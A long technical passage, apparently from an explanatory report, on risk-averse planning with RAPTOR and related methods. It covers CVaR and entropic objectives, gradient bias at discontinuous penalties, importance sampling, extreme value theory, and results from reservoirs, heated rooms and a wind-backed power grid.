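| Wet | −10 | +4 | 25% | 4.6% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Storm | −40 | +8 | 25% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Weighted effect | | | +2.8 | +7.5 | +8.1 | +8.0 |

All four objectives favour releasing more water, but the three risk-averse ones do so almost three times as strongly. The mean-variance weights are negative for the two best scenarios because both returns are more than 1/θ (10 points) above the average. Releasing more water makes the dry scenario worse, and the mean-variance planner counts this as a small gain.

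The set of worst runs used to compute CVaR changes with the plan, but RAPTOR treats the cutoff for that set as fixed during each update. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula justifies this, because moving the cutoff slightly away from its best value barely changes the CVaR.

The risk parameter β equals −θ in the preprint, but the 2022 paper defines the entropic utility with β equal to θ. The 2022 paper also lists negative values of β for its experiments, which would make the planner seek risk under that definition. The resulting plans were cautious, so the listed values are almost certainly −θ.

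It is unclear how large a CVaR tail Patton and colleagues used, and therefore how cautious their CVaR planners were. They define α as the tail and use values of 1, 2.5 and 5 per cent, but their gradient formula averages the worst N × (1 − α) runs, which would be 95 to 99 per cent of them. They also describe the variance as shrinking when α rises, although a larger tail should make a planner less cautious.

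### A lower bound on the best policy

RAPTOR can optimise either an open-loop plan or a policy network. With a network, it propagates the gradient back to the weights, and this calculation must account for how an early action changes later states and therefore later actions.

Patton and colleagues prove that the entropic utility of the best open-loop plan is a lower bound on the best policy's. Suppose a coin toss decides whether tomorrow is wet or dry. The owner loses nothing if tomorrow's release suits the weather and 10 points if it does not. An open-loop plan has to fix the release today and is wrong half the time, so its utility at θ = 0.1 is −6.2. A policy can choose the release after the coin toss, so its utility is 0.

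The proof rests on a general form of this comparison. If X_a is the return from action a, then

U(max over a of X_a) ≥ max over a of U(X_a)

On the left side of the inequality, the planner chooses its action after the random event, while on the right it chooses before. Choosing later is at least as good in every scenario as fixing any action in advance, and the entropic utility never falls when returns improve, so the left side is at least as large. The proof applies this inequality at each step in turn, then uses the recursive form of the entropic utility to merge the nested utilities into one, which is the utility of the best plan.

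If a planner finds a plan with a utility of −6.2, some policy therefore does at least as well, but training the planner's network may not produce that policy. RAPTOR's network also receives only the state, not the date, so even perfect training might not let it match a plan that needs different actions in the same state on different days. In the experiments, policies sometimes did worse than plans.

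### The tests and their settings

Patton and colleagues tested RAPTOR on the five linked reservoirs, the five heated rooms and a navigation task. In the navigation task, an agent has to cross a flat area from the lower left to a goal region in the upper right. Each step's reward is minus the distance to the goal. A zone in the middle adds a random error to the agent's position, in proportion to the distance it travels inside the zone. Elsewhere the error is tiny. The shortest route goes straight through the zone. Open-loop plans were not revised during execution in any of the three tasks, so in the navigation task they could not correct errors picked up in the zone.

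| Setting | Navigation | Reservoirs | Heated rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 20 | 50 | 125 |
| Scenarios per update, 2022 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| θ for mean-variance, preprint | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |
| θ for mean-variance, 2022 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 |
| θ for entropic utility, 2022 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.0001 to 0.005 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Test runs per planner, preprint | 10,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 |

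In the preprint, Patton and colleagues raised θ from zero until the variance of the open-loop plan's return fell significantly. The lower variance of those plans therefore partly results from how they chose θ. They then used the same θ for the policies, which makes the policy results a fairer test. They had tuned the other settings for the risk-neutral planners.

The 2022 paper reports a grid search over risk parameters and learning rates. Its main text describes choosing the learning rate by each planner's own utility, but its appendix describes scoring the grid by expected reward. If the search used expected reward, it favoured risk-averse planners that gave up little return, so the published results may understate how much return is usually lost by avoiding risk.

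The values of θ used for mean-variance are very high. At θ = 100, every run more than 0.01 points above the average has a negative weight, and even at θ = 2 the threshold is only 0.5 points. Returns of the risk-neutral reservoir plan ranged over roughly 1,000 points, so these planners were in effect minimising variance, with little weight on the mean. They still became safer, presumably because overflows caused most of the variance.

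A high θ also concentrates the entropic weights. At θ = 2, a run that ends 10 points below another gets about 485 million times the other's weight. When returns in the heating problem differ by hundreds of points, the plan in practice depends only on the worst of the 4,096 scenarios. In the preprint's tests of the exact entropic utility, numerical overflow limited θ to 0.001 for navigation and reservoirs and 0.0001 for heating. At these values, the reductions in variance were much smaller.

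### Lower water and warmer rooms

In the 2022 navigation tests, the risk-neutral plan went through the zone and missed the goal more than half the time, while the risk-averse plans went around the zone. Increasing risk aversion generally narrowed the distribution of returns and lowered the average return.

In all five reservoirs, the risk-neutral plan almost always kept the water higher than the risk-averse plans did, and overflows gave it very low returns in its worst runs. Patton and colleagues single out CVaR as especially good at limiting these worst outcomes.

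Using a policy instead of a plan also helped, even without risk aversion. The lowest reservoir return rose from about −1,000 with the risk-neutral plan to about −150 with the risk-neutral policy. It was about −4 with mean-variance policies, and losses were minimal with CVaR policies. The exception was an entropic policy with θ = 0.001, which had a comparatively large worst loss.

In the workshop paper's version of the reservoirs, the penalty is 50 points for each unit of overflow and 0.005 for each unit of shortage. If the 2022 version used the same penalties, a return of −4 means that at most 0.08 units overflowed during the whole run, but the total shortage could have been as high as 800 units. The returns are therefore much better evidence about floods than about water supply.

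In the heated rooms, the risk-neutral plan kept temperatures low to save on heating and often incurred the large penalty for a cold room. The risk-averse plans kept the rooms warmer, at a slightly higher heating cost. The mean-variance plan kept them warmest, and the entropic and CVaR plans were almost identical.

The policies behaved less consistently. In the preprint, the risk-averse policy always kept rooms warm enough to avoid the penalty, while the risk-neutral one kept them near the threshold. In the 2022 version, the risk-neutral policy kept the rooms warmer than the risk-averse ones. It avoided the large penalties but lost points on heating and distance from the target. Patton and colleagues call this result somewhat counter-intuitive and suspect the network was hard to optimise. They had to stop training it early, before its losses jumped.

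CVaR plans for the heated rooms were also hard to optimise when α was small. Patton and colleagues suggest this is because the planner discards most of its samples. If α is the size of the tail, an α of 1 per cent leaves 40 of the 4,096 scenarios to guide a plan with 625 separate actions.

The small number of samples is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The same α left only about 10 scenarios in the reservoir problem, where the paper reports no such difficulty. In a simpler test, *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) minimised the average of the worst 1 per cent of losses using 2,000 simulated outcomes per update, which leaves 20 in the tail. The losses were heavy-tailed, and the best solution was known. Both the plain sample average and an estimate based on extreme-value theory, which fits a curve to the tail, moved steadily towards that solution, although the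 policy had only two parameters to adjust.

### How often the planners failed

The preprint and the 2022 paper present their results mostly as distributions of returns rather than rates of violation. A narrow distribution does not show how often a room became too cold, and none of the three versions includes a count of cold rooms. Only Patton and colleagues' workshop paper reports failure rates, all for open-loop plans.

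| System | θ | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, missed goal | 0 | 92.29% of runs |
| Navigation, missed goal | 1.25 | 0.17% of runs |
| Navigation, missed goal | 2.5 | 0.09% of runs |
| Reservoirs, overflow | 0.0000001 | 0.67% per step |
| Reservoirs, overflow | 0.000001 | 0.65% per step |
| Reservoirs, overflow | 0.00001 | 0.54% per step |
| Reservoirs, overflow | 0.0001 | 0.61% per step |
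| Reservoirs, overflow | 0.001 | 0.17% per step |

The navigation rates come from 300,000 runs of each plan. The risk-neutral plan missed the goal in more than nine runs out of ten, yet it had the higher average return. The reward measures distance to the goal at every step and includes no penalty for ending outside the goal region, so getting close sooner by the direct route outweighs a miss at the end. If arrival matters, the reward should include it. Risk aversion nearly eliminated the misses even without this, because the noise that made the returns vary also pushed the agent off course.

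Reservoir overflows were about four times rarer at the highest θ than at the lowest. The rate fell from 0.67 per cent, or about one overflow in every three 50-step runs, to 0.17 per cent, or about one in every twelve. Nearly all of the improvement came at the highest setting, and the rate rose between θ = 0.00001 and θ = 0.0001. Each plan was tested in 275,000 runs, so chance in the testing is unlikely to explain that rise. The search probably found a worse plan at θ = 0.0001. The papers do not describe repeating the training with different random draws, so it is unclear how much such results would vary.

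### Different results for the average return

Risk aversion would normally lower a planner's expected return. The 2022 paper describes this as the usual pattern for open-loop plans, with the CVaR plan for navigation as an exception.

The preprint reports that the risk-averse planners had both lower variance and higher expected returns for the reservoirs and heated rooms. This was true of both plans and policies. Patton and colleagues explain that the reservoirs incur penalties only outside the safe band, so staying inside it also improves the average return. The workshop paper also reports that the average return for the reservoirs tended to rise with risk aversion.

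The navigation results also differ between the versions. In the preprint, the risk-neutral plan had the lowest expected return of the four planners because it often failed to reach the goal. In the workshop paper, the risk-neutral plan had a higher expected return than the risk-averse plan. The preprint's risk-neutral policy had the highest expected return of the four. It also crossed the zone, but it could correct its course afterwards.

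For policies, the 2022 paper agrees with the preprint. All three risk-averse objectives gave better returns than the risk-neutral one in both the reservoirs and the heated rooms. As with the CVaR plan for navigation, the risk-neutral planner almost certainly failed to find the optimum for its own objective, so these comparisons reflect how well each planner searched as well as which objective it used.

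### Later software and newer planners

A RAPTOR training run takes less than three minutes on a consumer computer. The method is now available in general-purpose software: the simulation toolkit pyRDDLGym lists the 2022 paper among the sources of its planner, JaxPlan. JaxPlan turns a system's RDDL description into a simulator that supports gradients. It can replan at every step, compute an open-loop plan or train a policy network. It can also give the network the date, which RAPTOR's network did not receive.

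pyRDDLGym offers nine objectives. Besides the mean, variance, entropic utility and CVaR, they include value at risk and two measures that count only returns below the mean. For CVaR, α is the size of the tail. Users can also write their own objective. According to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrddlgym-jax*, some of these objectives arrived gradually, with value at risk added only in version 2.6.

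JaxPlan also handles some systems that RAPTOR could not, such as those with on-off decisions. It replaces abrupt rules, such as "if the temperature is below the threshold", with smooth approximations. According to the documentation, these approximations can accumulate large errors over long horizons, and the optimisation leaves out complex limits on states or actions, so users have to express such limits through the reward or build a Lagrangian for them. Choosing CVaR in JaxPlan does not by itself enforce a safety limit.

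*Risk-aware planning with RAPTOR in JaxPlan*, a worked example from pyRDDLGym, trains two policy networks on a power-generation problem from the 2023 planning competition. One maximises the expected return, and the other maximises the average of the worst 10 per cent of returns (CVaR). Each network was trained for 40 seconds and tested over 200 runs, and the CVaR network's returns were more stable. Each training update used 128 scenarios, so the CVaR network learned from only about 12 of them at a time.

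In a newer run of the example, pyRDDLGym used 512 scenarios per update and a tail of 15 per cent, and the returns were again more stable with CVaR. But the risk-neutral network's test score fell from a best of −27 to −1,192 at the last update. With swings this large, one training run for each objective is weak evidence about which is better. Like most of the RAPTOR results, the example shows distributions of returns and does not count power shortages.

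RAPTOR has to optimise the plan again whenever the owner wants a different level of caution. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) avoids this by training a network to generate plans by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A second network predicts the quantiles of each plan's return. As the first network generates a plan, the gradient of a risk measure steers the plan towards the desired risk. For CVaR, the planner averages the predicted quantiles in the lower tail. The owner can therefore switch between cautious, risk-neutral and risk-seeking plans without retraining. However, RS-Diffuser relies on a network's predictions of the tail, whereas RAPTOR simulates the tail with a model of the system. A rare disaster that the second network underestimates will therefore hardly affect the plan.

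## Errors from sampling and gradients that make a planner miss rare penalties

In several RAPTOR tests, risk-averse planners achieved a higher average return than the risk-neutral one. An exact risk-neutral planner would have found the plan with the highest average return, so the one tested must have missed it.

Patton and colleagues attribute the result for the heated rooms to the risk-neutral planners' attempts to save on heating. But a planner that maximises expected return should heat more once the penalties for cold rooms outweigh the saving. It may fail to do so if the sampled scenarios contain none of the rare penalties, or if the gradient omits them even when they are sampled.

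### Penalties missing from the sample

An event with probability p occurs in none of N independent scenarios with probability (1 − p)^N. The table gives this probability for the numbers of scenarios per update in the RAPTOR preprint: 128 for the rooms, 1,024 for the reservoirs and 8,192 for navigation.

| Probability of the event | 128 scenarios | 1,024 scenarios | 8,192 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
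| 1 in 100 | 28% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 36% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 44% |

A planner needs about 3/p scenarios for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an event of probability p even once, and far more to estimate that probability. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) gives the relative error of a one-scenario estimate as √((1 − p)/p). Averaging N scenarios divides this by √N, so a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 100/p scenarios when p is small. The robot in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) fails in about 0.036 per cent of simulated runs, or one in 2,800, so estimating its failure rate with a 10 per cent relative error would take about 280,000 runs.

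The damage depends on whether the planner keeps the same scenarios throughout. If it does, it can choose a plan that scores well only because the sample lacks rare events. In the single-reservoir example with limits of 60 and 100 units, 40 per cent of 50-day samples contain no inflow above 40 units. If the largest inflow in the sample is 30 units, no level from 60 to 70 incurs a penalty in that sample. The penalty therefore does not steer the planner towards 60, although at 70 the actual reservoir overflows on 5 per cent of days.

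If the planner draws new scenarios for every update, the gradient of a penalty that grows gradually is correct on average. Most updates raise the water level slightly too far, and an occasional one lowers it sharply. Small steps average out these errors, but a short search with large steps may not.

A lack of overflows in the samples is an unlikely explanation for RAPTOR's reservoir results. In the workshop version, the least cautious plan overflowed in about one in three runs, so 1,024 scenarios would contain hundreds of overflows. The overflow penalty also has a usable gradient. It is more plausible that the search stopped too early.

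### A penalty without a gradient

The heated rooms have a different problem, because their penalty jumps. Let m be the average temperature that the heating produces in a room, and let the actual temperature be m + σξ, where ξ is a standard normal disturbance. A penalty of K applies at or below the threshold L. With Φ for the standard normal probability and φ for its density, the expected penalty is

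K × P(m + σξ ≤ L) = K × Φ((L − m)/σ)

and its slope with respect to m is

−(K/σ) × φ((L − m)/σ)

In the earlier example, σ is half a degree and the target is half a degree above L. If K is 10 points and the room is on target, warming it lowers the expected penalty at a rate of 20 × 0.242, or 4.8 points per degree.

RAPTOR takes the slope within each scenario and then averages the slopes, instead of averaging first. Within a scenario the penalty is either K or zero, and a tiny change in temperature doesn't change it unless the room is exactly at L, which has probability zero. The penalty's average slope is therefore zero, however many scenarios the planner draws. The general theory in the RAPTOR preprint assumes a differentiable reward, but the reward for the rooms is discontinuous at L.

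If the reward doesn't penalise heating, this gradient only reduces the distance from the target. The planner therefore aims exactly at the target, leaves the room too cold in 15.9 per cent of steps and loses an average of 1.99 points a step. The true optimum is 0.59 degrees warmer, where the room is too cold in 1.5 per cent of steps and the average loss is 0.79 points a step.

### How risk aversion can hide the error

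RAPTOR's mean-variance planner gives more weight to the gradients of scenarios with low returns. The fixed penalty does not affect a scenario's gradient, but it lowers the return by K, so scenarios in which the room is too cold get much more weight. A room below the threshold is also below its target, so the penalty for distance from the target provides a gradient towards more heat, and the planner warms the room.

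The table shows the temperatures at which the weighted gradient becomes zero in the one-step example.

| Planner | Aim above target | Steps too cold | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, scenario gradients | 0 degrees | 15.9% | 1.99 |
| Mean-variance, θ = 0.5, scenario gradients | 0.26 degrees | 6.3% | 1.09 |
| Mean-variance, θ = 2, scenario gradients | 0.47 degrees | 2.6% | 0.82 |
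| Risk-neutral, exact gradient | 0.59 degrees | 1.5% | 0.79 |

Both risk-averse planners do better on average than the faulty risk-neutral one, but neither beats the true optimum. They are less cautious than their objective requires. With an exact gradient, the planner with θ = 2 would aim about 1 degree above the target and leave the room too cold in only 0.15 per cent of steps.

The effect depends on the penalty for distance from the target. If the reward contained only heating costs and the fixed penalty, every scenario would favour less heat, and reweighting the scenarios could not change that.

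This explanation is derived from the published reward and gradient formulas, and Patton and colleagues do not propose it. It assumes that their software did not smooth the jump. Starting the risk-neutral search from the risk-averse plan would be one way to test it. If small steps then made the average return worse, the problem would be the gradient rather than the starting point.

### Collisions, friction and tennis

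In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022), Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues studied this bias in simulated physical systems, where collisions and friction cause jumps. They compared the *pathwise gradient*, which RAPTOR uses, with the *likelihood-ratio gradient*, which needs only the result of each run and stays correct at jumps.

In one test, a ball had to strike a pivoting bar to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Hitting nearer the end of the bar transferred more, but a ball aimed past the end missed. The search using the pathwise gradient drove the ball past the end and never recovered, while the search using the likelihood-ratio gradient settled at a safe distance from the end. In a tennis task with 21 policy parameters and 200 steps, the policy trained with pathwise gradients still missed many balls, while the policy trained with likelihood-ratio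 gradients succeeded from different starting positions.

Replacing a jump with a steep slope does not necessarily help. Suppose the cold-room penalty rises from 0 to 10 points over a hundredth of a degree. About 0.5 per cent of scenarios fall on this slope, each with a gradient of 1,000 points per degree. The average gradient over all scenarios is correct, but 54 per cent of batches of 128 scenarios contain none on the slope. In those batches, the penalty's measured contribution to the gradient and its variance are both zero, so the planner has no indication of the error. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*.

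Their remedy mixes the two gradients. It gives more weight to the one with the lower measured variance, but limits the pathwise gradient's weight when the two differ by more than a set tolerance. In their tests, the mixture generally did about as well as the better of the two.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026). They confirmed the bias but found the remedy hard to use, because the right tolerance ranged from 0.005 to 100 million across tasks. With only 10 scenarios, the remedy could also discard a useful pathwise gradient.

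One proposed check compares how much the returns vary with how much the gradients vary. Large swings in return with nearly constant gradients suggest a jump, and the planner then switches to the likelihood-ratio gradient. One setting of the check worked on all the repeated tasks. The check would easily catch the jump in the heated-room example. The scenario gradients on target have a variance of 1, but the returns vary enough to require a variance of about 82.

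Onoda and colleagues then tested three standard robot-control tasks, making contacts 10 times stiffer in one and 50 times stiffer in another. On these tasks, the method of Suh and colleagues did no better than weighting the two gradients by their variance. Applying that weighting separately at each time step worked best. Onoda and colleagues conclude that gradient noise matters more than bias in these benchmarks. That conclusion is less reassuring for a room with a fixed penalty, because the pathwise gradient there is exactly zero and has no noise to reduce.

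### Repairing the gradient at a jump

The simplest fix is to spread the jump over a wider range, so that it becomes a slope. In the room example, about 10 per cent of scenarios fall on a slope 0.2 degrees wide. A slope that is too wide makes the planner overcautious. For example, a slope 1 degree wide, centred on the threshold, overstates the benefit of extra heat by about 60 per cent at the best temperature.

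The likelihood-ratio gradient leaves the penalty as it is and differentiates the probability of each temperature. For any cost f and temperature T with density p,

slope of E[f(T)] = E[f(T) × slope of log p(T)] = E[f(T) × (T − m)/σ²]

For the fixed penalty, only cold scenarios contribute, and the expected gradient is exactly the true slope, −(K/σ) × φ((L − m)/σ). The planner can also subtract any constant from the cost without changing the expected gradient, because (T − m)/σ² averages zero. A well-chosen constant, called a *baseline*, nearly halves the variance here.

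| Estimate of the penalty's slope, room on target | Average | Standard error with 128 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Pathwise, jump | 0 | 0 |
| Pathwise, slope 0.01 degrees wide | −4.8 | 6.1 |
| Pathwise, slope 0.2 degrees wide | −4.8 | 1.3 |
| Likelihood ratio | −4.8 | 1.0 |
| Likelihood ratio with best baseline | −4.8 | 0.75 |

This comparison covers one room and one step. Suh and colleagues' upper bound on the variance of the likelihood-ratio gradient grows in proportion to the number of steps and the number of random inputs at each step, so the method becomes less attractive for long plans.

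The likelihood-ratio gradient can also be wrong when an action changes which outcomes are possible. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with a uniform distribution between 0 and θ, where the true gradient of the mean is 1/2 but the method gives −1/2. The single reservoir has the same problem because inflow cannot be negative, so the next level can never be below the level x that the planner chooses. At 50 units, raising x by one unit reduces the expected shortage by 0.63 units, but the formula gives an increase of 0.37. The pathwise gradient is correct here because the shortage has no jump.

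Another option is to keep the pathwise gradient and add the term it omits. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (2018) derives this term as an integral over the boundary where the jump occurs. For one room, the term is the height of the jump times the probability density at the threshold, which again gives 4.8 points per degree. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) notes that the efficient version works only for boundaries defined by linear conditions. Heat exchange between RAPTOR's rooms is cubic, so after several steps the boundary is no longer linear in the disturbances.

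### Sampling storms on purpose

None of these repairs helps if the sample contains no bad scenarios. *Importance sampling* draws bad scenarios more often than they occur and corrects for this by giving every sampled scenario the weight p/q, where p is the true distribution and q is the one the planner samples from. The weighted average then has the same expectation as an unweighted average of scenarios drawn from p.

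Suppose the reservoir holds 30.9 units, so that only an inflow above 69.1 units causes an overflow, with a probability of 0.1 per cent. A plain sample of 1,000 days contains one such day on average and none at all in 37 per cent of cases. The planner can instead draw inflows with a mean of 70 units and weight an inflow of y by

7 × e^(−y/10 + y/70)

A sampled day with an inflow of 80 units then counts as 0.0074 of a day. About 370 of the 1,000 samples overflow, and the relative error of the estimated probability falls from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 110,000 days to be as accurate.

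A poor choice of q, even one that looks sensible, can make the estimate worse than plain sampling. For the same reservoir, a normal distribution centred on 80 units with a standard deviation of 10 has a thinner tail than the real inflow, so a few extreme storms would have enormous weights and the variance of the estimate is infinite. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, first find a distribution that covers the rare event, then refine it under a restriction that keeps the variance finite. They warn that even with finite variance, an estimate from a limited number of samples can still be unstable.

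Another safeguard is to draw a share ε of the scenarios from the true distribution, so that no weight can exceed 1/ε. This limit applies to a whole scenario only if the planner chooses which distribution to draw from once per scenario. If it chooses again each day, the daily weights multiply, and the limit over 50 days is (1/ε)^50.

Optimisation adds a difficulty because the storms the planner needs to sample depend on the plan. At 58.3 units it needs examples of inflows above 41.7 units, while at 30.9 it needs inflows above 69.1. The planner can choose the sampling distribution q again after each update, but Lam and Meesena prove that this can still fail if the search starts from a risky plan, where the gradient may be exponentially larger than near the optimum.

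They show this by estimating an extreme quantile of a normal distribution with 2,000 updates. When the search started from 0, a very small step size made hardly any progress. A step size ten times larger sent the estimate past the target to about 5.4, and it returned very slowly. When the search started from 10, on the safe side, it stayed stable with importance sampling, while plain sampling needed 10,000 times as many samples per update. A reservoir planner could likewise start with very little water and let the search raise the level. However, the proofs assume a convex objective, which a policy network rarely has.

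*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a related sampling method to train a learner that optimises CVaR, exposing it to high-risk conditions more often than they would occur by chance. Training starts with nearly all runs and gradually narrows to the worst fraction, because a learner that discards its good runs from the start may never learn to recognise successful behaviour.

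### Estimating the tail from less extreme losses

Importance sampling requires a simulator and some idea of which disturbances cause trouble. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) point out in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* that this knowledge may be missing in complicated systems, such as large portfolios of exotic options. They use *extreme value theory*, which estimates very rare losses from the pattern of moderately rare ones.

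For a wide class of distributions, the excess above a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale b and a shape k, where k = 0 means an exponential tail and a larger k a heavier one. If r is the probability of exceeding u divided by the tail size α, then for k below 1

CVaR_α ≈ u + b/(1 − k) × (1 + (r^k − 1)/k)

and for k = 0 this becomes u + b × (1 + ln r).

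For the reservoir's daily inflow, the average of the worst 0.1 per cent is 79.1 units. In a sample of 1,000 days, the plain estimate of this average is the largest inflow, which has a standard deviation of about 13 units and is too low on average. About 135 of those days exceed a threshold u of 20 units. If the planner knows that the tail is exponential, fitting the scale to those 135 days reduces the error to about 5 units. If it must also estimate the shape, the standard large-sample formula gives an error of about 11.5 units, so most of the gain in this example comes from knowing the shape of the tail.

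If the threshold is too low, ordinary days distort the fit, and if it is too high, few observations remain. Davar and colleagues choose it with an automatic series of tests and use the plain average when no threshold fits. Their method varies each policy parameter in turn to see how the estimate changes, which is too slow for a large neural network. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* avoids this by differentiating the whole formula at once.

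Its main test concerns the seller of an option who offsets possible losses by trading the underlying share, whose price occasionally jumps upwards. Two networks were trained to minimise the average of the worst 0.1 per cent of losses, one using the plain estimate and the other using the fitted tail. They performed almost equally on 100,000 ordinary price paths. On 3,000 paths selected from the 0.1 per cent with the largest option payoffs, training with the fitted tail reduced the mean loss from 17.49 to 10.03 and the 95 per cent quantile from 49.2 to 35.5. The advantage persisted with training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths.

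The evidence is weaker for CVaR itself. In a separate comparison with four training runs per method, the fitted tail improved CVaR faster at first, but both methods ended at similar values. The paths with the largest payoffs are not necessarily the ones where a given network loses most, so a method can improve results on those paths a lot while improving CVaR only a little.

Extreme value theory would not fix the gradient in the heated rooms, because the method needs losses that change smoothly with the policy. A fixed penalty takes only two values, so it has no tail to fit. A designer could instead fit the tail of the temperature distribution.

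*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the fitted tail in a constraint that requires the mean cost plus an estimated quantile of the excess above it to stay within the budget. In navigation and speed-limit tests with a budget of 25, the method brought the average cost within the budget and kept it there, with returns similar to those of CPO. These averages don't show how high the cost was in the worst runs.

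Gao and colleagues also reuse runs from earlier policies when fitting the tail, which reduced the variance of the fit. They multiply each old cost by its importance weight, which preserves the mean but can distort the tail. For example, a run with a cost of 40 and a weight of 2 enters the fit as a cost of 80, which may never have occurred.

### A better estimate of the same average

The constraint of Gao and colleagues changes what the planner is trying to achieve, whereas importance sampling of an expected return only measures the same quantity more accurately. With plain sampling, the variance of the estimated mean is

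Var[Z]/N

Simulating more scenarios reduces this *estimator variance* but not the return variance, Var[Z], which is a property of the plan. At 58.3 units, a season's loss has a standard deviation of about 175 points. Averaging 10,000 simulated seasons estimates the mean loss with a standard error of 1.75 points, and importance sampling could reduce that error further, but neither changes the 175-point standard deviation of the next real season's loss.

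Better estimates can make a plan less safe. If a small sample contains too many storms, the planner holds less than 58.3 units, and more data lead it to raise the water again. In the heated room, by contrast, an exact gradient makes the plan safer, reducing the share of cold steps from 15.9 to 1.5 per cent under the risk-neutral objective. Reducing it further to 0.15 per cent requires changing the objective or the penalty.

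## Results from power grids, dams and buildings

Power grids allow a fairly direct measure of the cost of caution, because fuel has a price and planners also assign one to unmet demand. Khojaste and colleagues planned backup generation for a grid that depends on offshore wind. When the wind drops, gas-fired plants cover the remaining demand. The planner controls 13 of these plants on top of a base output of 6 gigawatts (GW). Each hour it can raise or lower total output by 1.5 GW, or leave it unchanged. Wind power can fall faster than that, so the planner has to decide in advance how much gas to burn as a precaution.

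The state consists of the hour of the year, the current output and one of four bands of *net demand*, the demand that wind does not cover. Khojaste and colleagues fitted the bands, and the probabilities of moving between them, to hourly demand records and buoy measurements of wind speed off Long Island from 2006 to 2020.

The risk-averse version minimises the CVaR of hourly cost. Searching for the threshold and the policy together is slow. After a day on a version with only 24 time steps, a commercial solver still had a gap of more than 17 per cent between its best solution and its proven bound. With the threshold fixed, the problem becomes a linear program. Khojaste and colleagues prove that the best threshold is always one of the possible hourly costs. Their planner can therefore try these costs in increasing order, and they show when it can stop.

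Khojaste and colleagues also tested a cap of 43.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh) on expected unmet demand in a year and a cap of 0.5 per cent on the share of hours with a shortage. They also tested bans on shortages that last several hours, which hourly CVaR does not single out. For a ban, the state has to include how long the current shortage has lasted. They simulated every plan on 17 years of data, from 2006 to 2023 excluding 2014.

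| Plan | Unmet demand | Change from risk-neutral | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 7,490 GWh | | |
| CVaR, worst 10% of hours | 2,928 GWh | −61% | +11% |
| CVaR, worst 1% of hours | 1,132 GWh | −85% | +35% |
| Cap on yearly unmet demand | 4,372 GWh | −42% | +0.1% |
| Cap on share of hours | 4,996 GWh | −33% | −0.1% |
| No shortage of three hours or more | 6,489 GWh | −13% | +0.7% |
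| No shortage of two hours or more | 4,330 GWh | −42% | +1.4% |

CVaR prevented the most shortages but was expensive, because it minimises cost only in the costliest hours and ignores fuel use in the others. Subtracting the penalties from the total costs shows that it burned 21 per cent more fuel than the risk-neutral planner at α = 10 per cent and 51 per cent more at α = 1 per cent. The two caps kept average cost as the objective and cut unmet demand by at least a third at almost no extra cost. A ban on all shortages was feasible only when a fourteenth plant was added to the original 13.

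### Three years outside the data

The last three years of the simulation, 2021 to 2023, come after the data used to fit the model and account for 43 per cent of the risk-neutral plan's unmet demand. Separating them from the earlier years changes the comparison considerably.

| Plan, compared with risk-neutral | Unmet demand, 2006–2020 | Cost, 2006–2020 | Unmet demand, 2021–2023 | Cost, 2021–2023 |
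|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 10% of hours | −38% | +14% | −91% | +0.2% |
| CVaR, worst 1% of hours | −74% | +38% | −99% | +24% |
| Cap on yearly unmet demand | −22% | +2.6% | −68% | −10% |
| Cap on share of hours | −22% | +1.7% | −48% | −7% |
| No shortage of two hours or more | −17% | +4.1% | −75% | −9% |

In the years used for fitting, every cautious plan cost more than the risk-neutral one, as expected, because the risk-neutral planner minimises average cost. The caps appear to add no cost over 17 years only because they saved money in the last three. Under the risk-neutral plan, unmet demand was about 0.3 per cent of the backup's output up to 2020 and 1.1 per cent afterwards, so the fitted model underestimated shortages in the later years. A risk-neutral planner with newer data would also have run more gas plants. The cautious plans happened to benefit from the model's error, and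 if net demand had fallen instead, they would have wasted even more fuel.

Up to 2020, the extra fuel burned under the CVaR plan for the worst 10 per cent of hours cost about five times as much as the shortage penalties it avoided. From 2021, it cost about the same as those penalties. An owner who considers the penalty accurate would reject this plan on the earlier years' results and be indifferent to it on the later ones.

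The model shows signs of error even in the years used to fit it. The planner with a cap of 43.8 GWh a year left an average of 237 GWh of demand unmet in those years, and met the cap only in 2015. This is probably because the model gives each band a single value of net demand for a given hour, which removes the peaks within the top band. Khojaste and colleagues report the amount of unmet demand but not the number of hours affected, so it is unclear whether the 0.5 per cent cap held. Data also seem to be missing for 2007 and 2015, because the costs for those years are too low for a full year at the base output. This makes it hard to compare years, but does not affect comparisons between plans in the same year.

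### Too little water or too much

In the grid model, more backup always makes shortages rarer, but with a reservoir, neither storing more water nor using more is always safer. *Implementation and assessment of alternative risk aversion methodologies*, a presentation by da Costa from the consultancy PSR, describes the risk on each side. If the operator uses the stored water and the season turns out dry, the country runs short of power. If the operator burns fuel to save water and the season turns out wet, the reservoirs spill and the fuel is wasted. A full reservoir in a wet season can also expose people below the dam to flooding.

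A planner averse to drought therefore stores more water than a risk-neutral one, and a planner averse to floods stores less. Whether a risk-averse planner keeps the water high or low depends on which losses the owner includes in the cost.

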